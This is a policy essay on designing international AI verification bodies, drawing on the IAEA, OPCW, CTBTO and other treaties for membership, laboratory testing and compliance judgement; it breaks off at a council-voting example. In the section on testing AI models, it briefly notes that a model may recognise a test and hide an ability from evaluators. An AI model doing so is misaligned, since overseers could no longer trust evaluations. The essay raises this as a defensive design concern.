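If a large group would agree only on weak rules, a body could start with a few committed states and admit others later. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued for this in 1998 as a way to reach deeper agreements, meaning ones that require states to change more of what they would otherwise do. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their argument with eleven states ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. The members vote on one level for everybody, and the state in the middle gets its way. That is the sixth state if all eleven belong, but the third if only the first five do, which makes the rule much stricter.

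A weak agreement among many states can reduce pollution more than a strict one among a few. For example, if eleven states prefer to pollute 1 unit, 2 units, and so on up to 11, their total with no agreement is 66. If the first five adopt a limit of 3 and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 63. If all eleven adopt a limit of 6, it falls to 51, assuming that the cleaner states do not start polluting more. However, Gilligan points out that the five least willing states might refuse to sign after losing the vote, so the reduction to 51 is not guaranteed.

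The case for starting small depends on the agreement growing over time, even if it achieves little at first. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* supports this case with a model in which a small coalition can become large. The model also suggests that narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov similarly argue that large groups struggle to agree on deep terms in a first trade agreement, though they expect the difficulty to disappear in later ones.

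For AI, the states most willing to join may not hold much compute. A group of committed middle powers could agree on strict inspections and begin next year, but it might cover only 5% of AI compute. The group would gain useful experience, but no frontier developer in the United States or China would have to change anything. Admitting states in sequence works for AI only if at least one of the states with the most compute joins early.

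Gilligan disputes the trade-off, arguing that it arises because the models force every member to adopt the same policy. In his own model, one state proposes a list of members with a separate target for each, and bargaining continues until all the invited states accept. A reluctant state can then have an easier target without weakening the other members' targets, so excluding it only loses its contribution.

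Historical precedent also supports his view. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89% of the world's market economies. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main chemicals, and each could have its own level of use.

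Letting obligations differ between members eases the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments for some AI rules more than for others. Inspection and reporting duties can easily differ, because some states have no large data centres to inspect. Budget contributions can differ too. But a ban on training runs above a certain size has to be the same for every member, because a model trained by one exempt member could endanger all of them. The trade-off therefore returns for that rule. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues also treat depth as having several dimensions in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). A sensible designer would set uniform limits on the few most dangerous activities and let nearly all other obligations vary.

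Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe both separate deals and a single agreement as wasteful. Separate deals multiply the work of negotiating, while a single agreement offers every state the same terms, however burdensome compliance is for it. Because so few states hold most of the compute, a body could tailor its terms for about a dozen of them and offer all other states a standard agreement.

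### When joining starts to pay

A state's incentive to join may depend on who has already joined. A forum post gives a simple model of this for AI firms, which face a similar choice about whether to accept common rules. The model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested it on states.

Let c be the coverage of the body. Membership is worth V0 + ΔV × c, so V0 is what a member would get even at zero coverage and ΔV is the extra value at full coverage. Joining costs C. There is also a chance p that the body wrongly penalises an honest member, which would cost that member F. The model sets the value of staying outside at zero. A state should join if

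V0 + ΔV × c − C − pF > 0

Solving for c gives the coverage at which joining starts to pay:

c* = (C + pF − V0) / ΔV

With C = 0.3, p = 0.1, F = 1, V0 = 0 and ΔV = 0.8, the threshold is (0.3 + 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.5. Other states would want to join the body of two large states, because its coverage of 0.72 is above the threshold. The body of 150 states has coverage of only 0.10, so its members would do better to leave.

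The threshold also makes timing a problem. If the two large states are equal, each brings coverage of only 0.36. Neither would want to be the only large member, but both gain if they join together, so they would probably have to sign on the same day.

The threshold is sensitive to wrongful penalties. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.75 and even the body of two no longer attracts anyone. A careless compliance judgement can therefore drive members away as well as being unfair to the accused. Benefits that do not depend on coverage lower the threshold. With V0 at 0.2 and the other numbers at their original values, it falls to 0.25.

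The model's most doubtful assumption is that outsiders get nothing. If the agreement prevents a disaster, everyone is safer, including states that never signed. Suppose outsiders receive a benefit of w × c. The threshold then becomes

c* = (C + pF − V0) / (ΔV − w)

With w = 0.2, the coverage threshold for joining rises from 0.5 to 0.67, still below the two-state body's coverage of 0.72. With w = 0.4, the threshold reaches 1, so joining is not worthwhile at any level of coverage. This is Barrett's problem again, in which the members' success makes it more comfortable to stay outside, so the body has to offer something that outsiders cannot have.

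### Activity that moves to non-members

Non-members can undermine an agreement as well as free-ride on it. A developer that dislikes the rules could move its researchers to a non-member state or rent chips there. In defending its proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, the MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that even a few emigrating researchers could make a large difference, because so few people can advance frontier AI. Members might also secretly send forbidden work abroad, and their companies would lobby against rules that foreign competitors escape. Small states may hesitate to join early, when there are many non-members to watch and few members to share the cost.

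The team replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can act without universal membership. Non-members could not buy the chips or the machines for making them, and their existing stock would wear out. Members would know who was using their data centres, so non-members could not rent computing power there instead. The agreement would also forbid members' citizens from assisting banned research anywhere. States that joined would get supervised access to compute, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

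The record of chip controls partly supports this argument. Smugglers have evaded American restrictions on a large scale, but outsiders can sometimes detect the smuggling. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A coalition that included China would also remove a large market for smuggled chips and give Chinese officials a reason to help stop the trade. If China stayed outside, the coalition would face the same smuggling, and China would be working hard to build its own chips.

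Controlling chips does less to stop non-members from developing better algorithms, which they could do on modest hardware. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that this could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, though it thinks a state short of compute would need many years. It also proposes escalating measures against anyone close to superintelligence, from sanctions to cyber operations and the seizure or disabling of hardware. Permanently applying these measures to states that never consented to the rules would be very hard to defend. The team argues for starting with a small coalition, but it ultimately wants at least as many states to adhere to the agreement as to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

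### The test-ban treaty's list of 44

If the designers of a verification body know which states are essential, they might require all of them to join before it starts work. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar rule. It can take effect only after 44 listed states ratify it, all of which took part in that year's negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule had a good technical basis, since a state with a reactor had at least some of the skills needed to build a bomb.

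The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. India objected to this clause during the negotiations and refused to sign, so the treaty depended from the start on a state that had already rejected it. By the end of 2023 more than 170 states had ratified, but nine of the 44 were not among them. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification.

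If each of the 44 states on such a list had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. In practice, states' decisions are not independent, and the chance may be even lower because each state can wait for a rival to ratify first.

The Montreal Protocol used a better rule. To take effect, it needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. No particular state had to ratify, so a small consumer could not hold up the rest.

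That rule would not quite work for AI, because the shares of compute are so unequal. With 72% of the compute, the United States would satisfy a two-thirds requirement alone. An 80% requirement would let the agreement start without China, since all other states together hold 90%. Only a requirement above 90% would make China necessary, and then any group of other states with a tenth of the compute could also block the agreement.

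The agreement could instead require ratification by the United States, China, and other states that together hold a set share of the remaining compute. If that share were half of the remaining 18%, members would hold 91% of the world's compute when the agreement took effect. This would give the United States and China a veto, but they would have one in practice under any rule.

The requirement should refer to current shares, because a fixed list would soon be outdated. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. So a country with few chips at signing could have many by the time the last parliament votes.

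### Different groups for different jobs

A designer can choose different members for different functions. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) made an early attempt at this, though for setting safety standards rather than for verification. It compares three groupings by how quickly they could respond to changes in AI, how legitimate others would find them, and how much expertise they would have.

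| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US-aligned states and the EU, the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
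| The states in the AI committee of two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not based on measurements, but the reasons for them are mostly persuasive. Like-minded states can agree on how much risk to accept. The United States and China may not be able to, but both would benefit from knowing what the other will do after an accident. The global committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members in 2024, and its parent organisations typically revise a standard every five years. At the current rate of growth, the compute sold each quarter would increase about a hundredfold in that time.

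The ratings need adjusting for verification. Koremenos and colleagues note that standards usually suit a large membership, because everyone gains when more states use them and nobody has much reason to cheat. But limits on frontier AI would give states a strong reason to cheat. Even if the Seoul signatories were expert and quick, they would also be a poor group for checking such limits, because China is not among them.

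The global group scores low on expertise because each country sends its national standards body, whose staff mostly lack deep knowledge of AI. The paper suggests that the national AI institutes advise those delegations or supply experts to the technical working groups. A large verification body could similarly keep all its members and give the difficult technical work to those able to do it.

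## Assigning inspections, laboratory work and sensors

The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO have very broad memberships, but a minority of states does much of the difficult technical work. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency had inspection agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, but only 13 states and the European Commission supply laboratories that analyse samples alongside the agency's own laboratories. Of the OPCW's 193 members, 24 have a laboratory that the organisation has tested and approved.

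### Nuclear inspections and samples

Nuclear plant operators measure their own material, and a national authority keeps the accounts and reports them to the IAEA. The agency deploys over 275 inspectors to check those accounts on site. By the IAEA's count, they carried out 3,136 verifications in 2023 over 14,302 days in the field, or roughly 50 days per inspector.

That year the inspectors also collected 565 samples of nuclear material and 600 environmental samples. Inspectors use samples of nuclear material to help check whether a plant's accounts are accurate. An environmental sample is usually a cloth wiped over a surface, which can pick up microscopic particles from work that the state never declared. The samples go to the agency's own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to other members of a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories. The agency labels the samples with codes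 so the analysts do not know which country each sample comes from.

The IAEA checks the network by regularly comparing different laboratories' results for each major technique. It also tracks how long every stage takes, from collecting a sample to reporting the result. The agency jointly operates a laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan, so nuclear material its inspectors collect there can be analysed without leaving the site.

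Members can supply measurements, but the agency evaluates what those measurements show about other members. For each state, a group of the agency's staff compares the laboratory results with the state's declarations, satellite images and trade data. The same group decides which inspections the state will get and how often.

Members do much of the work that makes inspections possible. In mid-2025, 23 states and the European Commission were working on 281 tasks for the IAEA through "support programmes". An American programme delivered a device that measures uranium in sealed cylinders without an inspector present. Sweden and Finland helped test a robot that checks spent fuel under water, and Australia wrote software to let it work with less supervision. The agency must authorise such equipment before inspectors rely on it.

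Training also depends on members, because building a reactor only for training would be impractical. New inspectors take a six-month course, and the agency held 34 training courses away from its headquarters in the year to June 2025, mostly at members' nuclear plants.

These contributions save the agency from paying for every laboratory, research project and training site, but they make it dependent on donors. In 2022 the IAEA had a regular safeguards budget of €152 million and €26 million in extra-budgetary money, about 15% of the total. A donor willing to fund a new robot may be less willing to replace old cameras. The IAEA owns about 55,600 pieces of safeguards equipment, which cost over €259 million. It expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing equipment will require more money than past contributions have provided.

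None of this helps if a state keeps inspectors out. In a June 2026 statement published by the UK government (2026), four Western governments noted that the IAEA could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The laboratories at Seibersdorf were as capable as before, but they had no samples of this material to analyse.

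### Sharing inspections with Euratom and ABACC

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had its own inspectors before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and its members did not want to give them up. The Soviet Union objected that Western Europe would be inspecting itself. Under a 1973 compromise, the IAEA uses Euratom's findings but has to verify them and reach its own conclusions.

For years this meant that two teams often did much the same work. In 1992 the two organisations adopted the principle of "one job, one person". When a task needed only one inspector, such as reading an instrument or counting a set of items, only one would do it, and both organisations would use the result. They also began to share equipment, laboratory analysis and training. Quality checks on the shared work allow each organisation to vouch for its own conclusion.

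The IAEA and the European Commission jointly developed software for reviewing instrument data, which the IAEA authorised for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025. Some national and regional authorities also provide cameras for joint use. Sharing cameras saves money and spares the plant a second set of equipment, but a fault in a shared camera can leave both organisations without footage.

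Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which they set up in 1991. Both had nuclear programmes outside international control in the 1980s. Each country lends ABACC experts who understand the technology and have a national interest in catching the other country cheating. The IAEA inspects alongside them and draws its own conclusions, which guards against the two countries excusing each other.

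ABACC has also developed a safer way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, and the IAEA has been trying it out in three states. But regional sharing did not remove the problem of secrecy. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. The two sides agreed to keep much of the equipment covered while inspectors checked what went in and out.

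### How a chemical laboratory earns its place

The OPCW gives more of its laboratory work to members than the IAEA does, and it has published its rules for choosing the laboratories. Its own inspectors collect the samples and can analyse some on site with portable equipment. Its central laboratory in the Netherlands prepares samples for dispatch and tests the laboratories that receive them. Designated laboratories, which any member state may put forward, then do the outside analysis. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes separate tests for environmental samples, such as soil, and biomedical samples, such as blood.

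For environmental samples, a laboratory first needs accreditation to an international quality standard. It must then have taken part in at least three of the last five OPCW tests and have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent ones. The OPCW has been running two tests a year, each lasting several months, so a new laboratory needs at least about a year and a half.

The test that ended in March 2026 shows how demanding this is. A South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals, and a Spanish one evaluated the answers. To get an A, a laboratory had to identify all seven and supply enough data to prove each one. Of the 25 regular participants, the OPCW (2026) gave 12 an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. A Hungarian laboratory named all seven correctly but got a D because it had not supplied enough data for any of them. This seems harsh but sensible,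 since a correct answer without proof would be of little use against a government that denied the accusation.

Designated laboratories must keep passing the OPCW's tests. After a failure, the OPCW can suspend a laboratory or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. A laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause and its remedy before entering the next test. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories, four of them under suspension. To judge by their published grades, the four are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, so laboratories in rich countries with large chemical industries are not exempt.

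The rules seem to select the right laboratories. Eleven designated laboratories in good standing took the March test as regular participants, and all 11 got an A. Only one of the other 14 did. The list dates from after the test, so it might leave out a laboratory that had just failed badly, but a single B would not have removed a laboratory with two recent As.

The system has also grown without lowering its standard, from 24 designated laboratories in 21 states in April 2022 (OPCW, 2022) to 29. The OPCW helps candidates by pairing them with experienced laboratories and exchanging staff. Even so, none of the 29 is in Africa, although laboratories in Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa took the latest test for a grade. Designation takes years of investment, and a state with little money may reasonably decide to spend it on something else.

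The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample the OPCW sends away for testing. This protects against mistakes, such as contamination in one laboratory. It also reduces the risk of bias, because the OPCW can choose laboratories in countries with different interests. Its list includes laboratories in China, Iran, Russia and the United States. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories worked on a case, which makes it harder for outsiders to pressure them.

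Secrecy about the laboratories can also cause trouble. In 2018, after the nerve-agent attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, Russia's foreign minister claimed that a Swiss designated laboratory had found traces of a different chemical agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that a BZ precursor had been in a control sample it had prepared to check the laboratories' work. The check had worked, but few people know what a control sample is, and the explanation came after the accusation.

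### What a second laboratory adds

In the earlier example of a second team of analysts, each team missed 20% of breaches, and both missed the same breach only 4% of the time because their errors were independent. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that two laboratories also miss 20% each, but that a shared fault, such as a bad reference sample, causes half of each one's misses. In 10% of cases the shared fault makes both laboratories miss the breach. In the remaining 90%, each laboratory misses it separately with probability q. Each laboratory's total still has to be 20%, so

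0.10 + 0.90 × q = 0.20

which makes q about 0.111. The chance that both miss is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111² ≈ 0.111

The second laboratory still cuts the misses almost in half, but misses are nearly three times as frequent as they would be if the laboratories' errors were independent. A third laboratory adds very little because it has the same fault.

| Laboratories | All miss, if errors are independent | All miss, if a shared fault causes half of each one's misses |
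|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

A body that already uses two laboratories should pay to find and remove the faults they share before it pays for a third. Using different instruments and methods would help, as would checking shared reference data. The OPCW maintains a common library of chemical data for its inspectors and designated laboratories, which saves a lot of work, but a wrong entry could mislead all of them.

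The March 2026 test suggests that laboratories find the same things hard. Averaged over the seven chemicals, the regular participants failed to identify and prove a chemical 16% of the time. If two laboratories had that failure rate and their errors were independent, both would fail on the same chemical about 2.6% of the time. But nine of the 25 laboratories failed on the same chemical, so two picked at random would both have failed on it 12% of the time. None of those nine was a designated laboratory in good standing. The best laboratories may share weaknesses too, but the test was too easy to reveal any among them.

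### The test-ban network and its twenty-year rehearsal

Distributing sensors differs from analysing samples because a sensor's location matters as much as its operator's skill. The test-ban treaty provides for 337 facilities in 89 countries, made up of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. There are 170 seismic stations, which detect vibrations in the ground. Another 80 stations collect radioactive particles from the air, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and 11 detect sound under water. The CTBTO had certified more than 300 of the facilities by the early 2020s.

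Host states generally operate the stations, and the organisation sets the technical standards and pays most of the costs. The main exception is the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which provide data on request and whose hosts pay most of the running costs. The stations attach digital signatures to their data so that the data centre in Vienna can detect tampering. Computers there match signals from several stations to estimate where and when an event took place, and analysts then correct the results. Members receive both the results and the original data, and decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

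A state that hosts a station can still switch it off. After an explosion during a Russian weapons test in August 2019 released radiation, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped sending data. But vibrations and radioactive particles cross borders, so stations in neighbouring states can detect them. The seismic network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although North Korea hosted no stations.

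Scientists had worked out most of the seismic system before the treaty existed. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), written by a participant from Italy, gives the history of the Group of Scientific Experts that designed it. Earlier technical discussions had gone badly. After an American underground test in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 km away. Scientists protested, and the commission changed the distance to 3,700 km based on a single recording from Alaska, which contained many other signals of similar size. At talks in Geneva in 1958, experts had to estimate how many suspicious events a year would need an inspection. The Soviet estimate was 20 and the American estimate was 100. Each estimate supported its government's position, since the Soviet Union wanted few inspections and the United States wanted many.

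In the 1970s two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings of experts would never settle such questions. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up a permanent group in 1976. It included scientists from both sides of the Cold War and invited experts from countries outside the conference, such as Australia and Norway. Its mandate was to specify the stations, communications and data centres that a test ban would need, and it did not have to decide whether a ban was a good idea.

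The group then ran three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes. Earthquakes made good test material because they are frequent, resemble explosions in useful ways and are not military secrets.

In the first trial, in 1984, stations exchanged short summaries of each signal, including its arrival time and strength, mainly over the world's weather-reporting network. The second, in 1991, added complete recordings, which went to as many as four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. For the third trial, which began in January 1995, the group replaced these centres with one prototype in Arlington. More than 50 countries took part by running stations, providing data or sending staff. Console reports that the centre's bulletins eventually contained 99,212 events.

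A single centre avoided the expense of processing all the data four times, and probably also avoided arguments about which centre was right. The members lost the built-in comparison between centres, but they could recover much of it because anyone who received the original data could repeat the analysis themselves.

The United States hosted the prototype, but visiting scientists from many countries helped to develop and run it. The centre operated until February 2000 and then handed its work over to the new organisation in Vienna. By early 2002 that organisation had all the software and employed or worked with many people who had taken part in the trials. The transfer is a useful example of a capable member building something expensive that the others could use and then giving up control of it.

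Verifying AI may not take twenty years. Governments were not negotiating a test ban for much of that time, so the scientists had no deadline, and communications were extremely slow at first. The third trial, which experts were planning in late 1993, started only a little over a year later.

### When politics decides who does the work

All these bodies check whether a member can do a task before relying on its work. Other international projects start with what each member should get in return for its money.

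ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a good example. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute mostly in kind, by building parts of the machine, and often split the production of similar parts so that several members can learn to make them. For instance, South Korea agreed to make four of the vacuum vessel's nine sectors, and Europe agreed to make the other five.

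This arrangement spreads knowledge very well, but it makes building a machine difficult. Parts from different continents have to fit together precisely, and the central organisation has limited control over the members' suppliers. Engineers found that the edges of ITER's first vessel sectors deviated from the design and needed repairs before welding. ITER once expected to begin operating in 2016, but a plan it presented in 2024 has research operations starting in 2034. In-kind contributions explain only part of this delay, since the pandemic, technical problems and regulatory questions also contributed.

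The European Space Agency (ESA) follows a rule called geographical return. It aims to give companies in each member state a share of its contracts that matches that state's share of the funding. A simplified version of the measure is

return = share of contracts ÷ share of contributions

A state that pays 10% of the budget and wins 8% of the contracts has a return of 0.8, and ESA will try to find it more work. A company may therefore win a contract because of where it is based. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued that this rule fragments the industry and that ESA should phase it out.

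The rule makes a programme less efficient, but the programme may still achieve more if the rule stops members from abandoning it. Most of ESA's programmes are optional, and a finance minister is much more willing to pay for a satellite if the country's engineers will build some of it. In November 2025 the members promised ESA a record €22.1 billion. They could easily have promised less without a guaranteed return, though nobody can know. ITER's members have also stayed in the project through long delays and many political disputes, including Russia's war against Ukraine.

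This defence is weaker for laboratory work in a verification body, because a bad laboratory can spoil the result that everyone is paying for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 samples each contain evidence of a breach, and that good laboratories miss 10% of breaches while weak ones miss 30%. If the good laboratories test all the samples, they miss 10 breaches. If the states with weak laboratories pay half the budget and receive half the samples in return, the total number of missed breaches rises to 20.

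A verification body could still offer members benefits in return for their funding, such as buying cameras from their companies, training inspectors at their sites and helping their laboratories to qualify. The IAEA's support programmes already let members contribute in kind, but members volunteer for tasks that the agency needs done, and the agency has to approve new equipment before using it. This keeps some of the political benefit without exempting contributors from testing.

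### Data centres

Inspectors could fairly easily use the counting methods, seals and cameras of nuclear inspection on chips. Shared equipment would suit the United States and China if experts from both countries examined it before installation. Each country could then read the same power meter without installing its own devices in the other's data centres. They should also take some separate measurements, because a fault in the shared meter would give both countries false readings.

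The test-ban network is a less exact model. Its digital signatures and central processing would work just as well for power meters, but a power meter measures only the data centre where it is installed, whereas a seismometer in Norway can detect an explosion in Russia. If a host switches off the meter, no neighbouring station can replace it, and satellite images show only the outside of the building. An AI agreement would therefore need a strict rule about interruptions, such as the right to inspect within a few days whenever a meter stops reporting.

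The CTBTO can also share its original data with every member because earthquake recordings have little commercial value, but detailed records from a data centre might expose a company's methods. The United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of similar concerns about proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The first trials of the seismic network suggest a compromise in which data centres routinely report short summaries, such as power use and the number of active chips, and provide details only when a summary looks suspicious. The seismologists chose this method because their communications were slow, but it would also protect companies' secrets.

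ABACC is an attractive model for two rivals, since each side would inspect the other with a third party present. But Argentina and Brazil are only a partial precedent, because they had already begun to trust each other by 1991 and neither had nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia were more intense rivals, and their nuclear arms treaties included no third party. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Russia halted inspections under the New START treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the following year. A third party could not have forced Russia to continue, but it might have kept some cameras and records in place while the two governments were not speaking. Including a third party in AI verification would probably be worth the extra cost.

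### AI models

The OPCW's system is the most useful precedent for testing AI models. A central office could secretly train a dangerous ability into a model, or falsify part of a training record, and ask candidate laboratories to find it. The laboratories would have to prove their findings, as they do in the chemical tests. Because copies of a model are identical, giving two laboratories the same sample would be easier than it is with soil.

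Moving a copy of a frontier model's weights would be much riskier than moving a few grams of soil, because a thief who took the copy would have the product itself. The analysts would therefore have to go to the model. The laboratory at Rokkasho is a precedent for working on site, and the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could serve the same purpose for several countries. Two teams could test the same model there separately, but a fault in the computers they shared could affect both sets of results.

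Shared faults are likely to be worse for AI than for chemistry because a model, unlike a chemical sample, may be able to recognise a test and hide an ability. Such a model may deceive two excellent teams at once, particularly if both use the same published tests. The second team would then add much less than its budget suggests, as in the invented calculation above. Teams should write their tests independently and keep them secret from each other until both have reported.

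A laboratory that finds an ability planted by an examiner might still miss one that emerged during ordinary training. This is less of a problem for chemists, because sulphur mustard is the same substance wherever it comes from, and they know its chemical structure. If an AI laboratory took a year and a half to pass three tests, the models used in the first would be out of date by the time it passed the last. Designation for AI would need more frequent tests, perhaps every two or three months, with new material each time.

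Testers could practise verifying AI before there is a treaty, as the seismologists practised on earthquakes. Several AI developers publish their models, and some research groups also publish their data and code, so testers could work on real training runs without asking anyone to reveal a secret. A few countries could start by trying to confirm how much computing power a published model had used, giving one team the full records and another only the meter readings. They could invite American and Chinese scientists to this first trial to compare their answers.

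## Assigning the judgement of compliance

A trial on published models might show that scientists from rival countries can agree on a measurement. Someone would still have to decide whether a measurement proves that a state broke its promise, and the existing bodies do not leave that decision to the scientists.

### Why inspectors do not give the verdict

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board, not the inspectors, decides whether a breach has occurred. If it finds one, it must call on the state to correct the breach and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

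One reason for the separation is that measurements rarely establish whether a state has complied. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Identifying uranium particles in a laboratory does not establish whether a government's explanation is honest, or whether years of poor explanations amount to a breach.

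A finding of non-compliance can also have severe consequences. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's finding, though nobody can say how much the finding mattered to that decision. Governments are understandably reluctant to let an agency's employees make such accusations alone. Separating inspection from judgement probably helps the inspectors too, because they have to return to the accused country and ask for more access, which is easier if someone else made the accusation.

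The drawback is that a political body can put off an awkward decision. The Board has a legal duty to report findings of non-compliance, but according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), it deferred the report in June 2025 to give Iran more time, and again that September. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. That may have been reasonable diplomacy, but an AI body could not allow many such delays. If training compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow more than fivefold in 15 months.

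The separation also does not stop an accused state from calling the process political. Iran, Russia and China complained in a joint statement that the referral risked "politicizing" a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The objection is odd because the statute has always left the decision to governments.

### How three bodies choose their judges

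The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO all separate measurement from judgement, but they give the judgement to different groups of states.

| Body | Who judges | How states get seats | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A Board of 35 | 13 designated for advanced nuclear technology, 22 elected | A majority of those voting; two-thirds for the budget |
| OPCW | An Executive Council of 41 | All elected, with regional quotas and 16 seats for states with large chemical industries | 28 for most decisions of substance; 31 to stop a challenge inspection |
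| CTBTO | Each state for itself | A council of 51, shared among six regions, would approve inspections | 30 to approve an inspection |

The IAEA's outgoing Board designates to the next Board the ten members "most advanced" in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member of any region that has none of the ten. In practice this makes 13 designated members, which can stay for decades. All the agency's members then elect the other 22 for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for most regions. Elected members have to stand down when their term ends.

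Nobody has settled what "most advanced" means. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes a group of experts who began work on the question in 1995. They largely agreed on the criteria but not on how much each should count. During a review in 1969–70, the United States had described the designated states as "de facto permanent members".

Changing the number of seats has been even harder. In 1999 the members approved an expansion from 35 seats to 43, but it has yet to take effect. Two-thirds of all members have to accept it, and 90% of those voting have to confirm a list that assigns every state to a region. Some states still belong to no region and so cannot serve on the Board. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some replied that even having one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

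Once its members are chosen, the Board can decide fairly easily. In September 2026, 23 members voted to report Iran to the Security Council, three voted against and eight abstained. Russia and China were among the three, but they have no veto on the Board. The Arms Control Association thinks the Security Council is unlikely to act, because both countries can veto action there. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused.

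The OPCW's members elect all 41 states on its Executive Council. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Eastern Europe five, and Western Europe and its allies ten. The remaining seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Within the regional quotas, 16 seats go to states with especially large chemical industries. But a large industry does not guarantee a seat. Russia, for example, failed to win re-election in 2023.

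Most substantive decisions need votes from two-thirds of the whole Council, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In April 2018 Russia proposed that it and Britain jointly investigate the Salisbury attack. Six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against and 17 abstained, which left it 22 votes short. Only the conference of all the member states can suspend a member's rights, and it counts only votes for and against. In April 2021 it suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, after investigators had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. Wasil and colleagues note that the case remained largely unresolved, partly because Russia protected Syria in the Security Council.

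The OPCW's rule for starting an investigation makes one hard to block. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. But a government still has to be willing to request one, and none did in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

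The CTBTO lets each government judge compliance for itself, and a false alarm in 1997 shows how this can work well. That August, seismometers recorded a small event near Russia's Arctic test site, and some American officials suspected a nuclear explosion. Seismologists in several countries examined the recordings and located the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the site. By November the American government had dropped the accusation.

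The seismologists could correct a powerful government because they had the same evidence it did. Few states would see an AI company's training records, so most would have to choose between an American verdict and a Chinese one. The CTBTO also cannot yet send inspectors to a suspected test site when its sensors are not enough. An inspection would need the approval of 30 of the 51 states on its council, but the council cannot exist until the treaty takes effect, so no government has ever been able to ask for that vote.

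### The arithmetic of an AI council

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a broad AI agreement could represent the whole world and still give the leading AI states permanent seats or extra voting power. An invented example shows what such seats would be worth. Suppose a council has 35 seats, of which ten are permanent and 25 elected, and needs two-thirds of all seats to find a breach:

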